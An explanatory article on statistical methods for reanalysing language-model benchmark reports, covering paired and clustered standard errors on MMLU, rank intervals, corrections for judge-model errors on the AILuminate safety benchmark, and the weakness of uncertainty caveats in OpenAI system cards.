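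Two runs of the same test may not be comparable if the answer key changed between them. If the logs contain the model's answers, the analyst can regrade them all with one key. If the logs contain only scores, the best option is to calculate the result with and without the affected questions. NIST recommends using difficulty estimates to find problematic questions. If the strongest models all give the same "wrong" answer to a question, the key may be wrong.

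Silent retries, in which some harnesses try again after a failure and store only the last attempt, are harder to detect. If a harness gives a model one more try after every wrong answer, a true success rate of 50% becomes a score of 75%. Retrying only after technical faults is safer, but still raises the score if the model's own mistakes cause some of the faults, for example by using up memory. Signs of retries include gaps in the attempt numbers, unusually long running times and more calls to the model than stored answers.

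The opposite problem occurs when a harness stores a model's first answer and reuses it in later runs to save money. All four runs then agree on every question, and the benchmark margin falls to zero. The analyst can check for this by comparing the full text of the answers. If long answers match word for word in every run, they are probably copies, and the analyst should treat the test as a single run.

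## Model comparisons and rankings recomputed: MMLU

People mostly read older reports to find out which model did better, and they can't tell that from an interval on each score alone. Suppose model A scores 74% and model B scores 70% on the same 500 questions. A's interval runs from 70% to 78% and B's from 66% to 74%. The intervals overlap, but as on Terminal-Bench, that doesn't prove the models are equally good. Both intervals include luck that the models share, such as an unusually easy set of questions. If both models' answers were stored, an analyst can remove the shared luck by comparing the models question by question.

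The same problem is harder when ranking many models on a test that covers many subjects. A good example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to virology.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Write aᵢ and bᵢ for the two models' scores on question i, dᵢ for the difference aᵢ − bᵢ, and d for the average difference over all N questions. Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the differences themselves:

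SE²(paired) = (1/N) × Σ (dᵢ − d)²/(N − 1)

The unpaired formula adds the squared standard errors of the two scores:

SE²(unpaired) = SE²(A) + SE²(B)

The variance of a difference is Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b), and the unpaired formula leaves out the last term. If the models tend to get the same questions wrong, the covariance is positive and the paired standard error is smaller than the unpaired one.

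In the example, suppose the answers divide as follows:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 310 | 60 |
| A wrong | 40 | 90 |

The difference is 1 on 60 questions, −1 on 40 and 0 on the other 400. Its average is 0.04 and its variance is about 0.2, so the paired standard error is 2.0 points. The interval for A's lead is therefore 0.1 to 7.9 points. The unpaired standard error is 2.8 points, which gives an interval of −1.6 to 9.6 points.

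The result is borderline, since the paired interval only just excludes zero and an exact test falls just short of significance at the 5% level. If the models were equally good, each of the 100 questions that only one of them got right would be equally likely to go to either, and a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would occur 5.7% of the time. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports a real case like this. Two small open models, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, were 0.46 points apart on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The usual approximation gave p = 0.049 and the exact test gave p = 0.054.

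The paired interval can't be calculated from a report that gives only the totals. A got 20 more questions right than B, but B could have correctly answered anywhere from none to 130 of the questions A missed. The paired interval could be as narrow as 2.3 to 5.7 points or as wide as −2.6 to 10.6. The unpaired interval assumes the models' answers are uncorrelated, which usually makes it too wide, because even unrelated models tend to miss the same questions. In 40 comparisons between open models, Kotawala found that an unpaired test would typically need about twice as many questions as a paired one.

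Miller asks authors of new reports to print the difference for each pair of models, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores. The correlation alone is enough to recover the paired result from two ordinary standard errors:

SE²(paired) = SE²(A) + SE²(B) − 2 × SE(A) × SE(B) × correlation

In the example, the correlation is 0.51. One extra number per pair would have let readers of many older reports make this calculation themselves.

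Miller also recommends planning the size of a test around the smallest gap that matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap at the 5% level, a test needs about

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(d)/gap²

Detecting a 4-point gap in the example would take almost 1,000 questions. With 500, the test would miss a true 4-point lead about half the time. Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for new tests, but his calculation contains an error. He says a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance of the difference from 1/6 to 1/9, while his formula gives 1/12. Correcting this lowers the requirement in his example from 969 questions to 727.

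His remaining advice is to reduce the noise in each answer, either by running each question repeatedly or by recording the probability the model gives to the right answer instead of just the answer it chose. This helps with an older report only if the evaluators stored the extra runs or probabilities.

### Questions that share a passage or subject

Pairing doesn't help with questions that depend on each other. If A understands a passage better than B, it may win all the questions about that passage, and these wins are not independent evidence. Miller's clustered standard error for single scores has a counterpart for differences. For each group g, let S_g be the sum of dᵢ − d over the questions in the group. Then

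SE²(paired, clustered) = (1/N²) × Σ S_g²

Deviations in the same direction within a group add up before they are squared, which makes the standard error larger, while deviations in opposite directions cancel. If the 500 questions in the example came in 250 pairs, and A's lead was always the same on both questions in a pair, the interval would widen to −1.5 to 9.5 points. That would remove nearly all the precision gained by comparing the models question by question.

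These are the figures behind the increases that Miller found for single models on two reading tests (DROP and RACE-H) and a multilingual mathematics test (MGSM):

| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

MGSM has ten versions of each problem. If a model always got all ten right or all ten wrong, the standard error would be √10, or about 3.2, times the ordinary one. The actual ratio of 1.9 means results on the versions are correlated, but each version still provides some separate evidence.

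The standard error of a comparison grows only if the gap between the models varies from group to group. A hard passage that lowers both scores equally has no effect. Kotawala measured this on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, using the stored answers of the top ten models on a public leaderboard. He calls a gap "unresolved" if it is smaller than 2.8 standard errors, the size a test would detect 80% of the time. Of the nine gaps between neighboring models, four were unresolved when he treated the questions as independent and six when he grouped them by subject.

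The fourth and fifth models were 6.6 points apart, but the lead came mostly from certain subjects. Grouping questions by subject reduced the gap from about 15 standard errors to 2.6. That is still above the usual significance threshold of 1.96, so calling the gap "unresolved" applies a stricter standard. The 2.6 figure is also rough, because it is based on only 14 subjects.

### Many comparisons at once

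A table of 15 models contains 105 pairs. If all the models were equally good, about five pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. At least one of the six pairwise tests showed a false difference in 19% of the simulations.

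The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, and in the simulation it lowered this rate to 4%. Holm's correction gives the same protection and detects at least as many real differences. With K tests, it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/K, the next with 0.05/(K − 1), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That comparison and all the later ones count as not significant.

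Mandujano Reyes then applied both corrections to six small models' stored answers to 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Five of the 15 model pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did afterwards.

Analysts can also test differences between models when a table gives only total scores, though less reliably. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) took the MMLU scores of nine models from Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 and ran unpaired tests on all 36 pairs. After Holm's correction for multiple comparisons, three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o.

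This result is fragile. The three gaps have uncorrected p-values of roughly 0.017, 0.025 and 0.029, and the smallest is just above Holm's threshold of 0.0167. A correlation of only 0.1 between the models' answers would make all three significant. Chandrahas therefore calls three an upper bound on the number of nonsignificant gaps, but grouping the questions by subject could raise that number again. He also notes that the table doesn't show whether all nine scores came from the same test setup.

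### From pairwise tests to rank intervals

Readers of a leaderboard usually want to know a model's place, and pairwise tests can give an interval for that too. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compare each model with every other in both directions. With M models and rank 1 as the best, a model's interval runs

from 1 + (number of models significantly better than it)

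to M − (number of models significantly worse than it)

If 3 of 15 models are significantly better than a given model and 9 are significantly worse, its rank is between 4 and 6. Each test is a paired t-test, which divides the average difference between two models' scores by its standard error. For each model, Holm's correction covers the 14 tests in each direction separately at a level of 2.5%, so the smallest p-value must be below 0.025/14, or about 0.0018, for any difference in that direction to be significant.

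The true rank can fall beyond the upper end of the interval only if at least one model counted as better is not actually better. Holm's correction limits the chance of such an error to 2.5%. The same limit applies at the lower end, so the interval contains the true rank at least 95% of the time.

That guarantee holds for a model the reader picked beforehand, but not for whichever model turns out to rank first. To cover the top-ranked model as well, Neuhof and Benjamini treat all 210 tests as one family, which lowers the first threshold to 0.05/210 and widens the intervals. This version is safer for an older leaderboard because most people look at the top of a table first.

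Bootstrapping the ranks fails when models are equally good, although it looks simpler. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), a companion paper, simulated such ties and required each interval to include every rank that the tied models share. Bootstrap intervals met this requirement only 66% of the time on average, compared with 98% for the intervals from pairwise tests.

### A certain ranking and an uncertain one

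Neuhof and Benjamini applied their method to stored MMLU answers from 15 models. Each model had answered every question under 100 variants of the prompt. The researchers drew 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects, which left 570,000 answers per model. They ranked the models three times, using the same average gap between each pair of models but a different unit for calculating its standard error.

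| Unit | Number of units | What the interval tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 570,000 | Nothing a reader is likely to ask | Exactly one possible rank for each model |
| Subject | 57 | Whether the ranking would hold for new subjects | Overlapping ranks, with three models that could be fourth |
| Prompt variant | 100 | Whether the ranking would hold for new prompts on the same questions | Nearly as clear as with single answers |

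The 100 answers to one question are closely related, and so are the questions in one subject. Treating each answer as a separate unit ignores this, so the sample seems enormous and the ranking looks certain. If two models differ on 20% of the answers, the standard error of the gap is then only 0.06 points. Neuhof and Benjamini say this version of the analysis applies only to the specific evaluation set, but its standard error, like the pooled one for repeated runs, is wrong for benchmark accuracy as well as generalized accuracy.

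To use subjects as units, we average each model's answers within a subject and treat the 57 averages as the data. When all subjects have the same number of questions, the resulting standard error is almost the same as Miller's clustered standard error with subjects as the groups. The intervals widen because the models' strengths differ between subjects. In clinical knowledge, for example, the models fall into several groups, while in virology the test can hardly separate them.

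The ranking with prompts as units stayed clear even when the researchers used only 57 of the 100 variants, matching the number of MMLU subjects, so the number of units doesn't explain the difference. The choice of subjects affects the ranking more than the choice of prompts does. That finding is less reassuring for an older report that used a single prompt, because the standard error from the choice of prompt is ten times as large for one prompt as for an average over 100.

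### Nobody sampled MMLU's subjects

The obvious objection to the wider intervals is that the 57 subjects are not a random sample of anything. The test's designers chose them, and no list of all possible subjects exists. Kotawala makes a similar point about questions. Unless they represent some larger population, he writes, the gap on exactly these items is a fixed quantity and needs no test. (If the models' answers vary between runs, even that gap isn't quite fixed.)

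The ranking still depends on the subjects even when the analysis treats them as fixed. An interval covers only the sources of variation that the analyst treats as random, and people who read it as if it covered the rest make a mistake that *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) calls the fixed-effect fallacy. When GPT-4 counted items in a list, the wording of the request and the kind of item substantially affected its performance, and an interval based only on random lists would miss that effect. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) describes a benchmark's aim as finding out how well a model should do on similar tasks, and few readers of MMLU care only about these 57 subjects.

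Neuhof and Benjamini's own check doesn't resolve this question. In the companion paper, they set aside ten subjects at random and used the other 47 to predict a range for each model's rank on a new subject. The ranges met their target for every model, though the target was only 45%. But the ten subjects resemble the other 47 because they were drawn at random from the same list, and subjects that MMLU's designers never considered may be different.

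An analyst can also take a middle course, which keeps the subjects fixed and treats only the questions within them as a sample. With C subjects that count equally, n_c questions in subject c and a standard deviation s_c of the differences within that subject, the standard error is

SE²(fixed subjects) = (1/C²) × Σ s_c²/n_c

Suppose model A leads model B by an average of 1.5 points over MMLU's 57 subjects. A's true lead varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 6 points, and having only 100 questions per subject adds noise with a standard deviation of 4 points to each subject's result. If we only want to compare the models on these 57 subjects, the standard error is 4/√57 and the 95% margin is ±1.0 points, so A is clearly ahead. If we want to generalize to new subjects, the standard error is √(6² + 4²)/√57 and the 95% margin is ±1.9 points, so A's lead could be due to chance.

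The fixed-subject interval is the right one for a claim that A is better at MMLU. If the older report concluded that A knows more in general, the claim extends beyond MMLU's 57 subjects, and the wider interval is the fairer test of it. That interval's label should state the assumption that other subjects would resemble these 57.

### Differences too small to matter

With enough data, even a trivial gap becomes significant. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore repeated their analysis with a margin of 2 percentage points, and counted one model as better only if its lead was significantly larger than that. The test statistic becomes

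t = (d − margin)/SE

The ranks then overlapped for all three units, including single answers. Much of the apparent certainty in the first ranking came from gaps under about 2 points, which few users would notice.

In the 500-question example, A's 4-point lead is only one standard error above a 2-point margin, so the data don't show that A is better by a meaningful amount. They don't show that the models are practically equal either, because the interval extends to 7.9 points. Neuhof and Benjamini describe models within the margin as practically equivalent, but that conclusion requires the whole interval to lie within the margin.

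An analyst who has seen the results can easily abuse the margin by picking one that keeps or removes a particular lead. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which tests whether models' behavior has changed, adapts a method that fixes its margins in advance. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest basing the margin on knowledge of the field, or choosing it on one part of the data and testing on another. With an older report, the scores are already known, so the most convincing approach is to publish the ranking at several margins and let readers see where each lead disappears.

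## Safety rates scored by another model: AILuminate

MMLU has an answer key, so a computer can score it with few mistakes, but most safety tests have no key. When there are thousands of responses, a judge model usually decides whether each one is unsafe. An interval calculated from the judge's counts covers the choice of prompts and chance variation in the responses, but not the judge's mistakes.

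Suppose a judge flags 78 of 1,310 responses as unsafe. The measured rate is 6.0%, with a Wilson interval from 4.8% to 7.4%. Suppose the judge also catches 90% of unsafe responses (its sensitivity) and passes 97% of safe ones (its specificity). About 45 truly unsafe responses would produce this count, because the judge would flag about 40 of them and about 38 of the 1,265 safe ones. The true rate would be 3.4%, well below the interval. A larger test would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

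AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, uses this kind of automated judging. Its prompts cover 12 hazard categories, such as hate speech and self-harm. In *AILuminate* (2025), the paper on version 1.0, MLCommons warns that wrong "unsafe" verdicts are much more likely than wrong "safe" ones, and that the error band around a result can span several grades.

### Three judges on the same responses

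Messing measured how much the choice of judge matters on this benchmark. He took the responses of four systems (GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1) to 36 demonstration prompts and dropped three responses, which left 141. Three judge models scored them under several wordings of the instructions. About 94% of the responses were clearly safe. The judges disagreed mostly about whether the refusals in the other 6% were adequate.

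| Source of variation | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Some judges are stricter overall | 43.8% |
| Responses differ within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagree about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Judges react differently to the wording of the instructions | 12.4% |
| Everything else | 6.3% |

The three sources that involve judges add up to 73%, and an ordinary standard error leaves them out. Across Messing's safety and ideology applications, that standard error was 53% to 70% too small, so the intervals should have been about two to three times as wide.

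The judges' share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing removed any one judge, so a single odd judge doesn't explain the result. But three judges give only a rough idea of how much judges differ in general, and other safety tests may have fewer borderline responses.

### Why more data made coverage worse

In Messing's Chatbot Arena simulation, ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt covered the whole panel's average, a win rate of 38.9%, only 78% of the time at 2,000 matches. A constant error of 1.3 percentage points is enough to produce that coverage:

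| Matches | 95% margin | Coverage if the judge is off by 1.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.6 points | 94% |
| 2,000 | ±2.1 points | 78% |
| 20,000 | ±0.7 points | under 4% |

With 100 matches, the interval is wide enough that it usually contains the panel's average despite the judge's error. More matches narrow the interval but don't reduce that error.

The coverage figures don't measure how close the judges were to human opinion, because the target was the judges' own average. In a separate check, Messing found that averaging over judges and prompts raised agreement with individual human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges rated responses on a scale, and from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared two responses directly. Even with averaging, the judges disagreed with more than a quarter of the votes. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports a similar figure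 for a newer judge, GPT-5.2, which agreed with human preferences in 68% of about 55,000 Arena comparisons.

A judge that is stricter with some systems than with others can also change their ranking. Equal strictness raises every system's unsafe rate but may leave the ranking intact. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured the effect of uneven strictness with nine judges that rated the quality of responses from 0 to 5. Even with unlimited questions, a single judge could not reliably separate two systems less than 0.40 to 1.09 points apart, depending on the benchmark. The median improvement in the published papers Anand examined was 0.28 points. The limits would be lower with current judges, because the panel included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one.

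### Re-scoring stored transcripts

If the transcripts survive, an analyst can measure the variation between judges without running the tested systems again:

1. Collect the full prompts and responses, the original judge's verdicts and the exact instructions it received.
2. Run the original judge again and check that it reproduces the published rate.
3. Add at least two judges from other developers. Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, so three models from one developer can seem more reliable than they are.
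4. Give every judge the original instructions and two rewordings.
5. Switch off response caching, and record the model version, time and response identifier for every call.
6. Report each judge's unsafe rate as well as the average.

The rewordings must keep the same task, rubric and answer format. In a test on MMLU, Messing tried a prompt that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off. Scoring the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

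The fifth step matters because cached judgments can make a judge look perfectly consistent. When Anand first repeated his judgments, 99.8% of the repeats were copies from a cache. Some reasoning models also returned nothing because he had set their token limit too low, so they dropped out of the panel without warning.

Messing's projections suggest that three judges and three wordings are a reasonable choice. Scoring his 141 responses this way takes 1,269 calls instead of 141 and is projected to cut the standard error by 49%. His full design, with five wordings and eight repetitions, takes 120 times as many calls as a single pass but is projected to reduce the error by only a further 5%.

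The interval depends on what the panel of judges represents. Suppose three judges flag 4%, 6% and 9% of the same 1,000 responses. The analyst can estimate the average verdict of these three judges by resampling the responses, keeping each one's three verdicts together. There are only three data points for estimating the average verdict of all reasonable judges, so a t-interval runs from about 0% to 13%. Printing the three rates next to the average is more informative than that interval.

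If the developer has retired the original judge, the analyst can still use its stored verdicts as one member of the panel. If only the published total survives, the new judges can show how much the rate depends on the judge, but not which responses the original judge got wrong. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that a new judge needs no new human labels if the analyst runs it on the responses that people have already labeled.

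### Correcting the rate with human labels

Re-scoring measures disagreement between judges, but determining which judge is right requires an outside standard, usually a sample of responses that people have labeled. The original judge doesn't have to be available for this comparison, as long as its verdicts on those responses still exist.

Write u for the true unsafe rate, r for the rate the judge reports, S for its sensitivity and C for its specificity. The judge flags a share S of the unsafe responses and a share 1 − C of the safe ones, so

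r = S × u + (1 − C) × (1 − u)

Collecting the terms in u gives r = (S + C − 1) × u + (1 − C), and therefore

u = (r + C − 1)/(S + C − 1)

For the 6% in the example, the corrected rate is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03/0.87, or about 3.4%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for judge models.

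When unsafe responses are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. A specificity of 0.96 instead of 0.97 would give a corrected rate of 2.3%, and 0.98 would give 4.5%. Lowering the sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80 would raise the rate only to 3.9%.

Both S and C are estimates, and the interval has to include their errors. Suppose people label 310 of the 1,310 responses, chosen at random, and find 300 safe and 10 unsafe. The judge had flagged 9 of the 10 unsafe responses and 9 of the 300 safe ones, which gives S = 0.90 and C = 0.97. It had also flagged 60 of the 1,000 unlabeled responses, so r is 0.06. With n unlabeled responses, m₀ labeled safe and m₁ labeled unsafe, the squared standard error is

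SE² = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − u)² × C(1 − C)/m₀ + u² × S(1 − S)/m₁]/(S + C − 1)²

The three terms in the square brackets account for errors in the reported rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. In the example, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, and the specificity contributes more than half of the variance. Lee and colleagues add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which improves coverage on small samples. Their interval for the example runs from 0.6% to 7.0%. In their simulations, these intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while ordinary intervals around the judge's rate almost always missed it.

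This interval is wider than the one from the human labels alone. People found 10 unsafe responses in 310, or 3.2%, with a Wilson interval from 1.8% to 5.8%. The judge's mistakes add more uncertainty than its 1,000 extra verdicts remove. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where none of seven judges was accurate enough for the corrected rate to improve on the same number of human labels used directly. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

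### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same labels more efficiently. It starts from the rate that people found and uses the judge only to adjust for an unusual sample. In a refined version called PPI++, the estimate is

u = h + λ × (r − r_L)

Here h is the human-labeled unsafe rate among the labeled responses, r_L is the judge's rate for the same responses, and r is the judge's rate for the unlabeled ones. The weight λ minimizes the variance of the estimate. If the judge is useless, λ is near zero and the estimate stays close to h.

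In the example, h is 3.2%, r_L is 5.8%, r is 6.0% and λ is about 0.38. The judge flagged a slightly larger share of the unlabeled responses than of the labeled ones, so the estimate rises to 3.3%.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts taken as correct | 6.0% | 4.8% to 7.4% |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | 3.4% | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| Human labels alone | 3.2% | 1.8% to 5.8% |
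| PPI++ | 3.3% | 1.7% to 4.9% |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that PPI has a smaller variance than the sensitivity and specificity correction on large samples if the labeled responses are a random subset. The PPI++ interval in the table relies on a normal approximation, which is rough with only ten unsafe responses.

Arawjo gives a formula for how much the judge adds. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, then m labels out of N responses are worth about

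m/(1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N))

labels without a judge. In the example, ρ² is 0.43, so the 310 labels are worth about 460. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2. He also recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition, but that is far too few for a rare behavior. At a true rate of 3.4%, 30 random responses would contain about one unsafe one.

Most versions of PPI assume that the choice of which responses to label doesn't depend on earlier results, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), so reviewers can't pick the responses that look suspicious. An older report may have a validation set in which half the responses are unsafe. PPI would be biased with such a set, but the sensitivity and specificity correction still works if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the validation set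 as on the evaluated responses. Neither method is reliable with labels that the developers used to tune the judge, because the judge will look more accurate on those than it is.

Choosing responses for labeling based on the model's flags can give a narrower margin than choosing them at random. With the same 310 labels, people could check all 78 flagged responses and a random 232 of the other 1,232. If they confirmed 40 flags and found one missed case, that case would represent about five in the full set, and the estimated rate would be 3.5%. The margin would be about ±1.2 points instead of the ±1.6 from PPI++, though the estimate of missed cases would depend on a single response.

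### Labels for each system

A report that compares several systems needs human labels for each of them, because a judge may make more mistakes on one system's responses than on another's. Fiedler tested this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B according to the answer key. One of his judges, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with S + C − 1 at 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. When Fiedler used one shared set of error rates for both models, the corrected scores put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 did not include the true gap.

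Dividing by a small S + C − 1 magnifies any mismatch in the error rates, so Fiedler recommends reporting S + C − 1 for every model. If it is close to zero or differs clearly between models, no correction will fix the comparison, and the report should make a weaker claim.

High agreement with people doesn't justify skipping the correction. In one of Arawjo's simulations with yes-or-no verdicts, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 produced false differences between equally good systems about 37% of the time, instead of 5%. A judge can agree with people on nearly every response and still consistently favor longer ones, for example. If one system writes longer responses, a large test will then show that small bias as a significant difference between the systems.

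### Shared mistakes and changed measurements

Several judges can make the same mistake. If they all accept responses that politely refuse but then give harmful advice, their unsafe rates will agree and the interval from re-scoring will be narrow. Messing says that his method measures consistency, and showing which judge is right requires human labels or other known answers.

Human labels can also be wrong, and none of the intervals above account for those errors. MLCommons asked a psychiatry group at Stanford to review responses about suicide and self-harm because ordinary annotators may miss unacceptable ones. If the people who label the sample miss the same cases as the judge, the judge's estimated sensitivity will be too high and the corrected rate will be too low.

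Re-scoring can also change what the test measures. A response to a prompt about defamation might contain no defamation but explain how to commit a crime. A judge that checks for any kind of harm would flag it, while one that checks only for defamation would pass it. AILuminate used several judge models in version 1.0 but has used a single evaluator, trained by MLCommons, since version 1.2. If the unsafe rate differs after such a change, the cause may be the new evaluator rather than a mistake in the old rate. To distinguish the two, the analyst needs both evaluators' verdicts on the same stored responses, and human labels for a sample of the responses on which they disagree.

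## When no interval can be computed: notes on the limits of the method

Every interval so far has needed some surviving data, such as counts, a spread over runs, stored answers or transcripts. If a report gives only percentages and its evaluators can't or won't supply more data, one can only add a limits note, which states what the method cannot show. Developers' reports already contain many such notes, but few help readers judge how far off a particular figure might be.

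### The notes in OpenAI's system cards

In the o1 system card, OpenAI asks readers to treat its tests of dangerous capabilities as "a lower bound for potential risks" because better prompting, further training, longer attempts or a different harness could bring out behavior that the tests missed. This warning concerns bias, an error that more questions or runs would not remove. It does not indicate the size of the sampling error, which is how much a score would vary if OpenAI repeated the test or drew similar questions.

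In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI calculated 95% intervals for the model's success rate per attempt by resampling the model's attempts at each problem. OpenAI warns that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". Resampling attempts captures the chance variation between attempts at the same problem, but not all the variation between problems. The card does not estimate how much too narrow the intervals may be.

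OpenAI describes this as a weakness on "very small datasets", but a larger test would not cure it. In the notation used for the virology tests, with N problems and k attempts at each, the resampled interval reflects only w/(N × k), the part that comes from variation between attempts. An interval for similar problems also includes b/N, the part that comes from variation between problems, so it is wider by a factor of

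√(1 + k × b/w)

N cancels out, so the factor is the same for a large test as for a small one. In Miller's example, where the model's chances of success range evenly from 0 to 1, b is 1/12 and w is 1/6. With 16 attempts per problem, the interval for similar problems would be three times as wide as the resampled one, and with 30 attempts it would be four times as wide. Those are realistic numbers, since OpenAI made 16 attempts at each public hacking challenge and 30 at each simulated network. (For accuracy on exactly the same problems, the resampled interval has the right target.)

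Some notes are even less informative. OpenAI ran its tests of dangerous capabilities with the model set to write longer answers than customers can request. It notes that this setting can affect scores, but not in which direction or by how much. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI attributes several drops in safety scores between GPT-4o and gpt-5-main, the faster GPT-5 model, to "natural noise in the evaluation" because they are not statistically significant. It does not name the significance test or give a margin of error.

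| Note | What it concerns | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results are a lower bound | Bias from weak prompting or tools | Ability may be higher | Not given |
| Intervals may be too tight | Variation between problems | Intervals should be wider | Not given |
| Answer length affects scores | Test settings | Not given | Not given |
| A drop is natural noise | Sampling error | Not given | Not given |

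### The argument for a note

When nobody can compute an interval for an older report, the argument that a note is at least a partial remedy rests on three premises: the note takes almost no effort to write, it is true, and readers who see it will treat the results with more care. The argument is sound only if all three hold for the notes that people actually write.

A note takes little effort to write, even for an outsider with no data. The original evaluators can state the number of questions just as easily, so ease is no reason to prefer a vague note to a specific one. Notes are also easy to copy. The o1 card and the GPT-5 card, published eight months apart, explain the lower bound in the same words and list the same changes that could bring out further behavior. A sentence that fits two different models and two different sets of tests provides no information about any single result. In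 the o1 card, it applies equally to a test with 18 coding problems and one with 500 programming tasks, so readers can't use it to rank the results by reliability.

Whether the note is true depends on what "lower bound" means. Better prompting or tools could reveal more ability, but a measured rate can also be too high by luck. In another part of the o1 card, o1 retrieved a virus's genome from a public database in 83% of attempts. OpenAI labels the results in that table as success rates over 10 attempts, but ten attempts can only give multiples of 10%. Five successes in six attempts is the only result from fewer than ten attempts that rounds to 83%, and its Wilson interval runs from 44% to 97%. The model's long-run success rate with the same prompts and tools could therefore be far below 83%, so 83% is not a lower bound in the statistical sense.

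If two scores are only lower bounds on what the models can do, their order doesn't determine which model is more capable. In the OpenAI o1 System Card, for example, o1 solved 13% of the college-level hacking challenges given 12 attempts at each, while o1-preview solved 25%. OpenAI attributes the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following, but it could also be chance. The card doesn't give the number of college-level challenges, only a total of "over a hundred" across three levels of difficulty. If 50 of them were college-level, the 95% margin on the 12-point gap would be about 15 points each way, treating the two models' results as independent.

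The third premise also depends on whether readers see the note. The o1 card puts its lower-bound note in a separate section before the results, so people can easily quote the 13% without it. The GPT-5 card repeats the note next to the hacking results, which is better. People can also leave out an interval, but they are more likely to include a short range from the same table cell than a paragraph from several pages earlier.

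### How readers respond to stated uncertainty

Experiments on other kinds of figures give some evidence of how readers respond when they see a note. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including a replication on a national sample and a field experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on topics such as migration, either alone or with a numerical range or a verbal statement that the figure was uncertain. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

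This counts against a common reason for leaving intervals out, the fear that they will make a report look unreliable. It also suggests that a vague note is a poor substitute for a range, since it reduces readers' trust more and gives them less information.

A later pair of experiments supports including a note even when no interval can be computed. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19* (2021), Schneider and colleagues showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about eye protection and the virus. They told some participants that the evidence was low quality, told others that it was high quality, and gave the rest no rating. Participants told the quality was low found the evidence less trustworthy than those given no rating, by 0.25 standard deviations, and thought eye protection less effective, by 0.19. Those given no rating responded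 much like those told the quality was high. If readers of system cards behave similarly, they will treat a rate reported without a note as reliable unless they have a reason not to.

The wording is also a problem. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu and colleagues (2014) found that people in 24 countries generally interpreted terms such as "very likely" in reports by the UN's climate panel as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Adding the numerical range next to the words brought interpretations closer to the intended meaning. The phrases "likely represent lower bounds" and "can lead to overly tight" have no numerical range beside them.

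A note therefore seems to make readers slightly more careful. But a note without numbers makes them more cautious about every result it covers, whether or not the caution is warranted. All three studies tested members of the public on topics other than AI, so people who read evaluation reports professionally may respond differently.

### Building a stronger note

A stronger note starts with the number of items and the number of times each was run. If the items come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, the note also includes the number of groups. The writer should check these numbers against the printed percentages, because a table's label can be wrong, as the 83% shows. If nobody knows the number of items, the writer should say so.

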